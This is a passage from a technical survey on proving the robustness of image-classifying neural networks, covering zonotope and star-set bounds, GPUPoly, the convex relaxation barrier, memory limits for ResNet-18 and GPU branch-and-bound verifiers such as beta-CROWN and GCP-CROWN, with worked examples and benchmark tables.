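Other verifiers propagate a geometric description of the set of possible values through the network. A zonotope is the set of points $c + e_1 g_1 + e_2 g_2 + \dots$, where $c$ is a center, the $g_i$ are fixed vectors, and each $e_i$ ranges from $-1$ to 1. Different neurons can share the same $e_i$, so the zonotope records how they vary together. In the one-neuron block, $x = e_1$. A common relaxation encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, which gives $h = \tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 e_2$. Subtracting $h$ from $x$ gives $y = \tfrac12 e_1 - \tfrac14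 - \tfrac14 e_2$, which ranges over $[-1, \tfrac12]$. This range is tighter than the one from intervals and the same as the one from linear bounds with $\alpha = \tfrac12$. PyRAT and CORA, which came third and fourth in the 2025 competition, both rely on zonotopes.

A star set also allows linear inequalities between the numbers $e_i$. It can therefore enclose a ReLU by $h \ge 0$, $h \ge x$ and $h \le (x + 1)/2$ at once, whereas CROWN uses only one lower line. This gives the exact range $[-1, 0]$ for the block, but computing a range from a star set generally requires solving linear programs. NNV and nnenum, which placed fifth and sixth in the competition, use star sets. Both can also compute the reachable outputs exactly by splitting a set at each unstable ReLU, and nnenum has more recently added preliminary support for bounds similar to CROWN's.

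### GPUPoly and networks with up to a million neurons

By 2020 the mathematics covered residual networks, and the main obstacle was running time. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, rewrote DeepPoly for graphics processors. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, so their program, GPUPoly, stores coefficients only for such patches. In a typical residual block, tracing a neuron back through two successive 3 × 3 convolutions leads to a patch of 5 × 5 positions, while tracing it back through a plain skip connection leads to a single position. GPUPoly aligns the two patches before adding their coefficients.

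It also skips work that cannot change the result. A quick interval pass first identifies some neurons as stable, and these need no tighter bounds. For the others, the program starts the backward substitution, checks the provisional bounds regularly, and drops each neuron as soon as they determine its sign.

GPUPoly was also designed to be sound for networks that run on real hardware. It stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds the endpoints outward, so the result covers different rounding modes and orders of calculation. This doubles memory use and more than doubles the number of arithmetic operations.

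Müller and colleagues tested six residual networks on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using one Nvidia V100 processor. Each percentage is the share of correctly classified images for which GPUPoly found a proof.

| Network | Neurons | Training | Radius | Correct | Proven | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | adversarial | 1/500 | 768 | 651 (85%) | 11.7 s |
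| ResNet18 | 558,000 | adversarial | 1/500 | 823 | 648 (79%) | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | certified | 8/255 | 371 | 244 (66%) | 4.0 ms |
| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | certified | 8/255 | 321 | 260 (81%) | 16.5 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | certified | 8/255 | 372 | 268 (72%) | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | certified | 8/255 | 356 | 229 (64%) | 34.5 ms |

The largest network has nine times as many neurons as the one the exact solver handled in 2019, and GPUPoly typically needed about a thirtieth of a second per image. That speed depends on certified training, which leaves so few neurons unstable that GPUPoly can stop most substitutions early. When it can't, a single image may take orders of magnitude longer than the median. The adversarially trained ResNet18 has the same number of neurons as the certified one, but its median time was more than 20,000 times as long, even at a much smaller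 radius. At 397 seconds each, its 823 images would take the processor almost four days.

The radius of 1/500 is about half a brightness step, so the proofs for the two adversarially trained networks cover fractional pixel values around the photograph but no other picture that an ordinary image file could store. At 8/255 the boxes contain many other pictures, but the networks tested at that radius classify only 32% to 37% of the images correctly. None of the six residual networks was trained in the ordinary way.

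Precision mattered as much as speed. Müller and colleagues also tried the hybrid of intervals and one backward substitution. On the two adversarially trained networks, it proved no images robust, while GPUPoly proved 1,299. On the four certifiably trained networks, it proved 581 and GPUPoly 1,001. Interval bounds are therefore too loose to be useful unless the network has been trained for them.

The same analysis was barely usable without a graphics processor. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the original DeepPoly took about 41 hours to analyze one image on a ResNet18 with certified training at a radius of 8/255. GPUPoly's median time for a network matching that description was 16.9 milliseconds. Hardware explains only part of this gap, since the original program also never stopped a substitution early.

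These results gave reason to think that fast incomplete bounds would scale to practical networks. Müller and colleagues called GPUPoly a promising step towards verifying real-world networks, and their ResNet18 had about a quarter as many ReLUs as the ImageNet version has on a 224 × 224 image. Xu and colleagues had used their hybrid to train a wide residual network on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, they could not certify 91.27% of the test images, slightly fewer than the 93.87% that Gowal and colleagues had left uncertified using intervals alone. Always guessing the same one of the 1,000 classes would leave 99.9% uncertified.

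Gowal and colleagues had instead concluded from their experiments that, with suitable training, a network can adapt to loose bounds, so tighter relaxations are unnecessary. But when an existing network must be verified without retraining, precision still limits what incomplete verifiers can prove. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note that these verifiers commonly fail more often as the network gets deeper or the radius larger.

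## Why large images and deep networks defeat the bounds

When bound propagation fails to verify a robust image, its bounds are too loose, and a faster computer would not tighten them. With photographs of ordinary size, the verifier can also run out of memory before it computes any bounds on the margins. Training also affects verification because it largely determines how many neurons are unstable.

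### How errors grow from layer to layer

The upper line of an unstable ReLU lies furthest above the true output at $z = 0$, where the gap is

$$\frac{u\,|l|}{u + |l|} .$$

Bounds of $-1$ and 1 give a gap of 0.5, and bounds of $-2$ and 2 give a gap of 1. Looser bounds widen the gap, which loosens the bounds on the next layer.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose that every neuron in a layer has bounds $-r$ and $r$, and that both are too wide by $\delta$. The upper line is $(z + r)/2$, so it sits $\delta/2$ too high. Now let a neuron in the next layer add ten of these outputs and subtract ten others, all with weight 0.4. Its upper bound uses the upper lines of the ten outputs it adds, and rises by $10 \times 0.4 \times \delta/2 = 2\delta$. Its lower bound falls by the same amount because of the ten it subtracts. In a chain of such layers the error at least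 doubles each time, and after ten layers it is more than a thousand times as large. (The weights are made up for the illustration, and in a real network some layers shrink the error.)

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) observes that this compounding often leaves the final bounds too loose for the verifier to reach a conclusion. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points to another source of error. The lines for each ReLU come from that neuron's own interval, and the intervals don't show which values can occur together. For example, two neurons may each reach 2 for some image, but never both for the same image.

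### The convex relaxation barrier

The tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU is the triangle that star sets use, which has two lower lines where CROWN has one. Researchers could reasonably hope that a verifier would do much better if it used the full triangle for every neuron and solved the resulting linear programs exactly.

To test this, Salman and colleagues first proved that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN, DeepPoly and the zonotope methods, cannot give a better bound than this optimum. They then computed the optimum itself, which takes two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its interval, and another for each wrong class. They spread the work over a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years.

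The networks were small, and the results below are for an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The attack column shows the share of test images that the network gets wrong, either unperturbed or after a gradient attack. The other columns show the share for which each method found no proof. The exact solver was the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues, with a time limit of one hour per image.

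| Radius | Training | Attack succeeds | No proof: fast bounds | No proof: optimal triangles | No proof: exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | ordinary | 20.4% | 75.9% | 65.7% | 48.7% |
| 0.03 | adversarial | 4.2% | 13.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.05 | ordinary | 53.4% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| 0.05 | adversarial | 6.1% | 33.1% | 23.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | adversarial | 15.9% | 71.3% | 61.6% | 34.4% |
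| 0.1 | certified | 13.4% | 18.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, the fast method left a gap of 55 percentage points between the attack and the proofs. The optimal triangle relaxation reduced it to 46 points, so 82% of the gap remained. Across all seven tests without certified training, one of them on a different network, between 64% and 97% of the gap remained.

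Some of that gap could be counterexamples that the attack missed. But at radius 0.1, the exact solver proved about 66% of the images robust, while the relaxation with optimal triangles proved 38%. The relaxation therefore accounts for at least 27 points of the gap.

Salman and colleagues also compared radii, including for convolutional networks and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius they could prove. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. These ranges are rough because they had enough compute for only ten images per dataset.

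More hardware would not have tightened the bounds, because the experiment had already found the best ones that the triangles allow. The network in the table above has only 200 hidden neurons, so its size cannot explain why the bounds are loose.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The barrier applies to methods that describe each ReLU only in terms of its own input $z$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with inequalities that relate a ReLU's output to the individual values whose weighted sum gives $z$. A fast propagation method based on these inequalities gave better results than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

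Another way past the barrier is to relax a group of neurons jointly, so that the verifier keeps some information about which of their values can occur together. These multi-neuron relaxations take considerably more computation to solve, but they are more precise in practice. For years it was unclear whether including enough neurons could make them exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that this is impossible in general, even for a method that treats all the neurons in a layer together.

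Their example has two inputs between $-1$ and 1 and computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$
$$\text{output} = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1| .$$

An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so this is still a ReLU network. The input $(-1, -1)$ gives $u = (2, 0)$, and $(-1, 1)$ gives $u = (0, 2)$. When $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both positive, their sum is $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. Therefore $u$ never comes near $(1, 1)$, and the network's smallest output is 1.

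Any convex region that contains $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ also contains every point between them, including the midpoint $(1, 1)$, where the output is 0. A verifier that passes convex regions from layer to layer cannot exclude this point later, so it cannot even prove that the output stays above 0.5.

In other networks the error can be arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues extended the result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers, and to smooth alternatives to the ReLU such as tanh. Like NP-completeness, the result describes only the worst case.

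Two methods can make the bounds exact. The first adds neurons that leave the network's function unchanged but carry additional information forward. The number of added neurons grows only polynomially. This method does not work for the triangle relaxation, which cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers. The second method divides the input set into smaller convex pieces and bounds each one separately. Multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

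### The memory needed for a ResNet-18

A standard ResNet-18 applies its first convolution to a 224 × 224 image and gets 64 channels of 112 × 112 values, which makes 802,816 ReLUs. Each of the four resolutions that follow has two blocks with two ReLU layers each, so the total is

$$802{,}816 + 4 \times (200{,}704 + 100{,}352 + 50{,}176 + 25{,}088) = 2{,}308{,}096 .$$

Backward substitution gives each neuron a row of coefficients. A dense matrix of the rows for the first 802,816 neurons, with one coefficient for each of the 150,528 pixel values, would have about 121 billion entries and take up 483 GB at four bytes per entry. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the winning team in the 2025 competition used a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The largest main memory available in the competition was 256 GB, on a machine without a graphics processor.

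Doubling the height and width of an image makes a dense matrix sixteen times as large, because there are four times as many neurons and four times as many pixel values. Dense rows for all the neurons of the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 that GPUPoly verified would take about 7 GB, and those for the ImageNet version would take about 1,390 GB.

Most of the entries in the first layer's matrix are zero because each neuron depends on only a patch of 7 × 7 pixels in three colors, or 147 values. Storing only the nonzero coefficients takes less than a thousandth of the space, or 0.47 GB for the whole layer.

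The saving shrinks further into the network. Suppose the coefficients of a neuron cover a patch that is $W$ positions wide. Müller and colleagues give a formula for the width after going back through one more convolution, with a filter of width $f$ that moves $s$ positions at a time:

$$W' = (W - 1)\,s + f .$$

The width roughly doubles where a convolution moves two positions at a time. The table applies the formula to the last layer at each resolution of a ResNet-18. The sizes are upper limits because patches near the edge extend beyond the image.

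| Layer | Neurons | Patch width in pixels | Coefficients on the pixels | Coefficients on the first ReLU layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 802,816 | 7 | 0.5 GB | none |
| Last at 56 × 56 | 200,704 | 43 | 4.5 GB | 18.5 GB |
| Last at 28 × 28 | 100,352 | 99 | 11.8 GB | 56.7 GB |
| Last at 14 × 14 | 50,176 | 211 | 26.8 GB | 136 GB |
| Last at 7 × 7 | 25,088 | whole image | 15.1 GB | 80.6 GB |

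By the last resolution, a patch can cover the whole image, so the sparsity is gone. The final column is larger than the one before it because the substitution must pass through the first ReLU layer before reaching the pixels, and that layer has more than five times as many values as the image.

GPUPoly can process the rows in chunks that fit in memory, so it doesn't have to hold them all at once. Versions of the same method built on standard libraries, which don't exploit the sparsity, ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. Processing the rows in chunks takes longer, but the rows are independent, so a larger cluster could shorten the running time. Money and engineering can therefore remove the memory obstacle, at least for a single pass of bound propagation.

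The number of pixels also affects how tight the bounds are, and better hardware does not change this. A linear bound with coefficients $a_j$ varies over the perturbation box in proportion to $\sum_j |a_j|$. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so if the coefficients are spread evenly and the sum of their squares stays the same, $\sum_j |a_j|$ is seven times as large. The same perturbation radius can therefore produce much wider intervals and more unstable neurons for the larger image.

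### Training and unstable neurons

On the small MNIST network in the exact solver's 2019 tests, adversarial training left more than four times as many neurons unstable as certified training did. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) made a broader comparison in *CTBENCH* that included ordinary training. They used a plain seven-layer convolutional network, drew 50 perturbed versions of each MNIST image, and counted the neurons that switched between active and inactive. Sampling can miss unstable neurons but cannot count stable ones as unstable, so the count is a lower limit. Ordinary training left by far the most neurons unstable. At radius 0.1, a network trained with interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained on adversarial examples. CIFAR-10 networks showed the same pattern. In the certifiably trained networks, the count was very close to the upper limit from interval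 bounds, so loose bounds made few stable neurons appear unstable.

A network can resist attacks well and still be practically impossible to verify. Mao and colleagues tried to prove robustness with MN-BaB, a verifier that combines multi-neuron relaxations with branch and bound. The percentages are shares of all test images. The certified rows use one of the strongest training methods in the comparison.

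| Dataset and radius | Training | Correct | Survives attack | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | certified | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |

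"About 0%" means that the verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. Ten failures are weak evidence that the rate is exactly zero, because a true rate of 20% would produce them about one time in ten. But the verifier had the same result at every radius on every dataset, including MNIST at radius 0.1, where an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 99% of the images.

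Verification results depend heavily on the perturbation radius. GPUPoly could verify an adversarially trained ResNet18 on most images, but the radius was 1/500, about a quarter of the smallest CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

Ordinary training makes verification harder because it produces more unstable neurons and more real counterexamples, for which no proof of robustness exists. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues at radius 0.05, the attack succeeded on 53% of the images with ordinary training and on 6% with adversarial training. With ordinary training, the attack failed on the remaining 47%, but the optimal triangles proved robustness for only 2% of all images and the exact solver for 6%.

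Some networks with ordinary training can still be verified. Müller and colleagues tested GPUPoly on a normally trained convolutional MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, and it verified 90% of the correctly classified images at a radius of 8/255. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 3,010 neurons, it verified 81% at 1/500. Both networks have only six layers, and the radius in the second test is again very small.

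Das and colleagues found that training had a large effect for another kind of perturbation, in which an attacker changes a limited set of pixels by any amount. Using zonotope bounds on CIFAR-10, their verifier proved 54% of the queries for a network with ordinary training, 58% for an adversarially trained one, and between 85% and 98% for four networks trained to have provable guarantees (certified training). On MNIST, the network with ordinary training did best, at 96.5%, and one of the four with certified training reached only 44.5%. The networks also differ in size, and some were trained against perturbations other than those tested. Certified training thus helps most reliably against the perturbations it was designed for.

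None of these comparisons includes a ResNet with ordinary training, so explaining why verification of such networks fails even on small images requires combining several findings. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images and does nothing to keep the inputs of neurons away from zero, which leaves many neurons unstable. A ResNet-18 then passes the resulting errors through 17 layers of ReLUs, almost three times as many as in the six-layer networks that GPUPoly could handle. Residual connections were invented to make deeper networks trainable, but Mao and colleagues note that the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with depth, and that one recent proposal for certified training is to make networks wider instead of deeper.

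Splitting unstable neurons into cases removes the looseness, but each split can double the work, so a computer a thousand times faster may handle only about ten more unstable neurons. In the small MNIST network from 2019, adversarial training left 425 more neurons unstable than certified training did.

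## Branch and bound on graphics processors, 2018 to 2026

Branch and bound can avoid trying every combination of signs by splitting only the parts of the box where the bounds are too loose. The verifier first computes a bound on the margin and stops if this proves the property. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one for each sign of the neuron's input. It bounds the margin in both, discards any subproblem where the bound proves the property, and splits the others again. The search ends when no subproblem is left or when the verifier finds a counterexample.

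The exact solvers of 2017 already used roughly this kind of branch-and-bound search. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel et al., 2018) described them as variants of one scheme, whose parts researchers can improve separately. Most later progress came from bounds that were tighter or faster to compute, better choices of which neuron to split, and ways to reuse results from earlier subproblems.

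### A proof with one split

Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The output $y$ is 0 for negative $x$, rises to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is at most 0.6.

Both neurons are unstable. For an upper bound on $y$, the verifier replaces the first ReLU by its upper line $(x+1)/2$. The second ReLU has a negative weight, so the verifier uses a lower line $\alpha(x - 0.5)$:

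$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\alpha(x - 0.5) \;=\; \left(\tfrac12 - 2\alpha\right)x + \tfrac12 + \alpha .$$

The largest value of this expression on the interval is $|\tfrac12 - 2\alpha| + \tfrac12 + \alpha$. The best slope is $\alpha = \tfrac14$, which gives 0.75, so the property remains undecided. The full triangle relaxation also gives 0.75 because at $x = 0.5$ it allows the first ReLU to output 0.75 and the second to output 0.

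The verifier then splits on the first neuron. If $x \le 0$, both ReLUs output zero and the bound is 0. If $x \ge 0$, the first ReLU outputs $x$ and the bound becomes $x - 2\alpha(x - 0.5)$, which equals 0.5 for every $x$ when $\alpha = \tfrac12$. Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof. The second neuron is still unstable when $x \ge 0$, but the verifier does not need to split it.

### Split constraints as multipliers

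In this example, the condition $x \ge 0$ shortens the input interval. For a neuron deeper in a network, the condition that its input is positive cuts through the box at an angle, and ordinary bound propagation can't use it. Early branch-and-bound verifiers therefore solved a linear program for every subproblem, which was slow and did not run on graphics processors.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include these conditions in bound propagation. Suppose that $f$ is the linear function whose minimum we want, and that $z$ is the input of a neuron we have split, also written as a linear function of $x$. In the subproblem with $z \ge 0$, subtracting a nonnegative multiple of $z$ can only lower $f$, so

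$$\min_{x \in B,\; z(x) \ge 0} f(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in B} \big( f(x) - \beta\, z(x) \big) \quad \text{for every } \beta \ge 0 .$$

The only constraint on the right-hand side is the box, so the usual formula gives its minimum directly. For example, let $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $z = x_1 - x_2$, with both inputs between $-1$ and 1. Ignoring the condition $z \ge 0$ gives a lower bound of $-3$, at a point that violates the condition. Subtracting $\beta z$ from $f$ with $\beta = 1$ leaves $x_1$, whose minimum of $-1$ is the exact minimum of $f$ under that condition. For the subproblem with $z \le 0$, the verifier adds $\beta z$ instead.

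This requires little change to backward substitution. If the output of a split neuron has coefficient $w$, the verifier passes $w - \beta$ back to the neuron's input in the positive case. In the negative case the ReLU outputs zero, so the verifier passes back only $\beta$. It then improves the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines together, using the same kind of gradient search as α-CROWN.

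Wang and colleagues proved that if the bounds on the hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program. A verifier that also improves those hidden bounds can get a tighter bound than the linear program. The multipliers are also needed for completeness. When the splits contradict each other, raising the multipliers increases the lower bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the subproblem. CROWN without multipliers can miss such contradictions and would need a linear programming solver to catch them.

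All of this is matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can handle a batch of subproblems at once. Wang and colleagues tested the method on three small convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour each. On one network, a verifier based on linear programs processed about 1,000 subproblems per property in 39 minutes on average, and 36% of the properties timed out. β-CROWN processed about 208,000 in two minutes, and 3% timed out. It handled roughly 4,000 times as many subproblems per second, partly because the older verifier ran on ordinary processors.

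On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, β-CROWN improved only slightly on CROWN's certified accuracy, proving 24.8% of 1,000 images robust compared with 24.1%. An attack showed that no more than 24.8% could be robust. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier with multi-neuron relaxations, got the same result as β-CROWN in about the same time. CROWN's bounds were evidently already tight on this network.

Splitting helped far more where the bounds were loose. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 1% with CROWN to 70.5% with β-CROWN, out of a possible 76.5%. For an adversarially trained convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it rose from 21.5% to 46.5%, out of a possible 65%. Verifiers can't always certify this much on adversarially trained networks, as MN-BaB's failures in the previous section show. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that all branch-and-bound verifiers,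 including theirs, were limited to fairly small models "far from the ImageNet scale".

### Cutting planes and groups of neurons

The verifier can sometimes avoid a split by adding an inequality that the relaxation lacks. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the outputs of the two ReLUs in the example. Whatever $x$ is, $h_1 - h_2$ never exceeds 0.5. The triangles don't imply this, because they allow $h_1 = 0.75$ and $h_2 = 0$ at the same time. If we add the inequality, we get

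$$y = (h_1 - h_2) - h_2 \;\le\; 0.5 - 0 ,$$

and the property follows without any split. An inequality that holds for the real network but excludes some points of the relaxation is a cutting plane, or cut. Mixed-integer solvers have long generated cuts automatically, but bound propagation could not use them in general.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which removed this restriction. A cut may involve neurons from any layers and the binary variables of the mixed-integer encoding. Each cut gets a multiplier, much as each split does in β-CROWN.

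The cuts come from a commercial mixed-integer solver that runs on the CPU with branching switched off. Meanwhile, the verifier runs branch and bound on the graphics processor and adds new cuts as they arrive. The solver computes the cuts for the original problem, before any splits, so they are valid in every subproblem. It finds better cuts over time, so the verifier starts with the easiest subproblems and leaves the hard ones for later.

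On the small network from the speed comparison above, cuts reduced the average number of subproblems from about 208,000 to 2,600 and the time from 118 to 4 seconds. The gain was smaller on cifar10-resnet, a set of 72 robustness problems for residual networks from the 2021 competition:

| Method | Proven, of 72 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2021 | 39 | 158 s |
| Mixed-integer solver with α-CROWN bounds | 46 | 125 s |
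| α,β-CROWN, 2021 | 58 | 100 s |
| GCP-CROWN | 63 | 53 s |

GCP-CROWN left nine problems unsolved, compared with 14 for the competition version of α,β-CROWN. The 2021 figures come from the competition's records, so differences in hardware and settings may account for part of the gain. The mixed-integer solver was much weaker by itself, but its cuts still helped a faster verifier.

Zhang and colleagues consider the multi-neuron relaxations in MN-BaB, also from 2022, a limited kind of cut because each relates a few neurons in the same layer. On a harder set of 30 problems for small convolutional networks, MN-BaB proved 10 and GCP-CROWN proved 23. There is no such comparison for residual networks because Zhang and colleagues list the cifar10-resnet models as unsupported by MN-BaB.

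### Learning from finished subproblems

Each subproblem that the verifier proves rules out a combination of active and inactive neurons. For example, if the property holds whenever neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, any counterexample must have neuron 1 inactive or neuron 2 active. When the verifier makes neuron 1 active in another branch, it can therefore fix neuron 2 as active too.

A record of the splits leading to a closed subproblem is useful when it omits the splits that the proof did not need. Recording every split would achieve little, because the search never visits exactly the same combination twice. If the verifier first split neuron 3, but the proof works for either sign of that neuron, the conclusion about neurons 1 and 2 also holds in the other half of the search, where neuron 3 has the opposite sign.

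NeuralSAT stores such conclusions as logical clauses. Kaulen and colleagues describe it as combining bound computations with conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind modern solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT. NeuralSAT runs on many kinds of networks without manual tuning, whereas many other verifiers need their settings adjusted for each benchmark.

BICCOS, a 2024 addition to α,β-CROWN, turns the results of branch and bound into cuts. If $a_i$ is 1 when neuron $i$ is active and 0 when it is inactive, the conclusion above becomes $a_1 \le a_2$. Unlike a clause, this inequality can tighten the relaxation before the verifier has split either neuron. Competition results measure each tool as a whole, so they can't show how much clauses or these cuts contribute on a ResNet.

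Verifiers can also reuse conclusions from one query to the next, as Marabou does when it searches for the largest robust radius. Elsaleh and colleagues showed that this is sound when the network is the same and the new query's sets of inputs and forbidden outputs lie within those of the earlier query. At each step of the new search, a separate logic solver compares the current neuron signs with the stored conclusions and either closes the subproblem or derives the signs of more neurons. Elsaleh and colleagues also used this method to find small sets of input features that suffice to determine a prediction.

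Incomplete verifiers can reuse parts of proofs too. A template is a box of values at a hidden layer for which the verifier has already proven that the rest of the network gives the right answer. If the values for a new query fall inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Suppose a network has seven layers and the template sits after the second. If half of the queries match, this saves at most $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac57$, or about 36% of the work. Creating and checking templates reduces that saving.

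Das and colleagues showed why the savings are often smaller. A neuron that is unstable in any matching question must also be unstable in the template, so a template that covers many different questions may be too loose to prove anything. Their program predicts where templates will save time and uses them only there. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the previous template method. They studied these limits on fully connected networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, which are much smaller than a typical ResNet.

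### Which neuron to split, and which subproblem to visit

Splitting on the wrong neuron can leave both subproblems almost as hard as the original. A common rule for choosing the neuron, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) tries the few splits with the best estimates and keeps the one that improves the bound most. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the average number of subproblems on the network discussed above from about 510,000 to 208,000.

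Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try splits two levels deep. This is expensive, so they do it only near the start of the search, where a bad choice affects everything below it, and then go back to a cheaper rule. Their score rewards splits that help on both sides. In Marabou, for example, a split that settles the signs of $a$ neurons in one subproblem and $b$ in the other scores

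$$\frac{ab}{a + b + 1} .$$

Settling five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while settling nine on one side and one on the other scores only 0.8.

Trying out a split can also show that another neuron is stable in the original problem, if that neuron's input is positive in both subproblems. Davis and colleagues used this inference in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, because α,β-CROWN adjusts its lower lines as the bounds change, which can loosen other bounds.

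The abstract's figure of up to 57% more solved problems comes from Marabou on the NAP benchmark, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47 out of 235. The properties in this benchmark concern broad regions of inputs described by patterns of active neurons. The result depends on the settings. Nine versions of the method solved between 36 and 47 problems, and four of them solved 36.

The results on residual networks are much more modest. Davis and colleagues added lookahead to α,β-CROWN and compared it with FSB, with a limit of six minutes per problem. The last two columns cover only proofs that required branching because bound propagation was not enough.

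| Benchmark | Problems | Solved, FSB | Solved, lookahead | Proofs by branching | Mean time for these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 72 | 59 | 60 | 19 → 20 | 69.5 → 64.3 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 112 | 112 | 90 → 90 | 23.3 → 19.6 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 129 | 130 | 116 → 117 | 26.1 → 22.7 s |

Lookahead made the proofs somewhat faster but solved only two more problems in total. In the table, branch and bound with FSB accounts for 116 of the 129 problems solved on TinyImageNet and 90 of the 112 on CIFAR-100. But on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, attacks and bound propagation had already solved 40 of the 59. That total of 59 is lower than the 63 that GCP-CROWN proved in 2022, so the two experiments probably used different settings, and their absolute numbers should not be compared.

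The order in which the verifier visits subproblems matters mainly when the property is false, because a single counterexample ends the search, while proving a true property requires closing every subproblem. Searching first where a counterexample is likely can therefore save time. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) estimates this likelihood from how badly the bound fails and how many splits the subproblem already contains. A variant makes some random choices early on in case the estimate is misleading. On 690 problems for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the paper reports speedups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, and the method worked best on false properties. GCP-CROWN uses nearly the opposite order, to give the solver time to find cuts for the hard cases.

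Other methods try to compute bounds fewer times. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that bounds usually improve with each split until the subproblem is proven. They therefore split several neurons at once, in growing steps, until a proof succeeds, and then search backward for the smallest number of splits that is enough, because a proof with fewer splits covers more of the original problem. On five small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this saved between 17% and 30% of the time on average. The bounds don't always improve, since α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes after each split and may get a worse bound. For one MNIST network, 28% of the paths through the search contained at least one step where the bound got worse, compared with less than 3% for the other four networks.

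Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team introduced in 2025, shrinks the region the verifier must consider. If two inputs lie between $-1$ and 1 and a split requires $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, then neither can be negative, and the verifier can use a box with a quarter of the original area. A smaller box tightens the bounds on hidden neurons and can make some of them stable. The verifier can also cut away parts of a subproblem where it has already proven the property. Kaulen and colleagues report that this reduced problem size and running time by more than half for networks used to show that a control system is stable. Classifying images with a ResNet is a very different task, so the gain may differ.

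### Why the number of subproblems still grows exponentially

A network that adds up $n$ copies of the two-neuron example, each with its own input, shows what pruning can and cannot change. Its true maximum is $0.5n$, and the best relaxation gives an upper bound of $0.75n$. To prove that the output is at most $0.6n$, the verifier must lower this bound by $0.15n$. Splitting the first neuron of a copy lowers the bound by 0.25 in one subproblem and by 0.75 in the other.

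With 10 copies, the search ends with 13 proven subproblems. It needs 129 with 20 copies and about 12 billion with 100. The network with 100 copies has only 200 ReLUs, but their signs allow $2^{200}$ combinations, or about $10^{60}$, so pruning removes almost all of the work. Each extra copy multiplies the number of combinations by 4 but the number of subproblems by only about 1.26. Pruning therefore makes the growth much slower, but it is still exponential.

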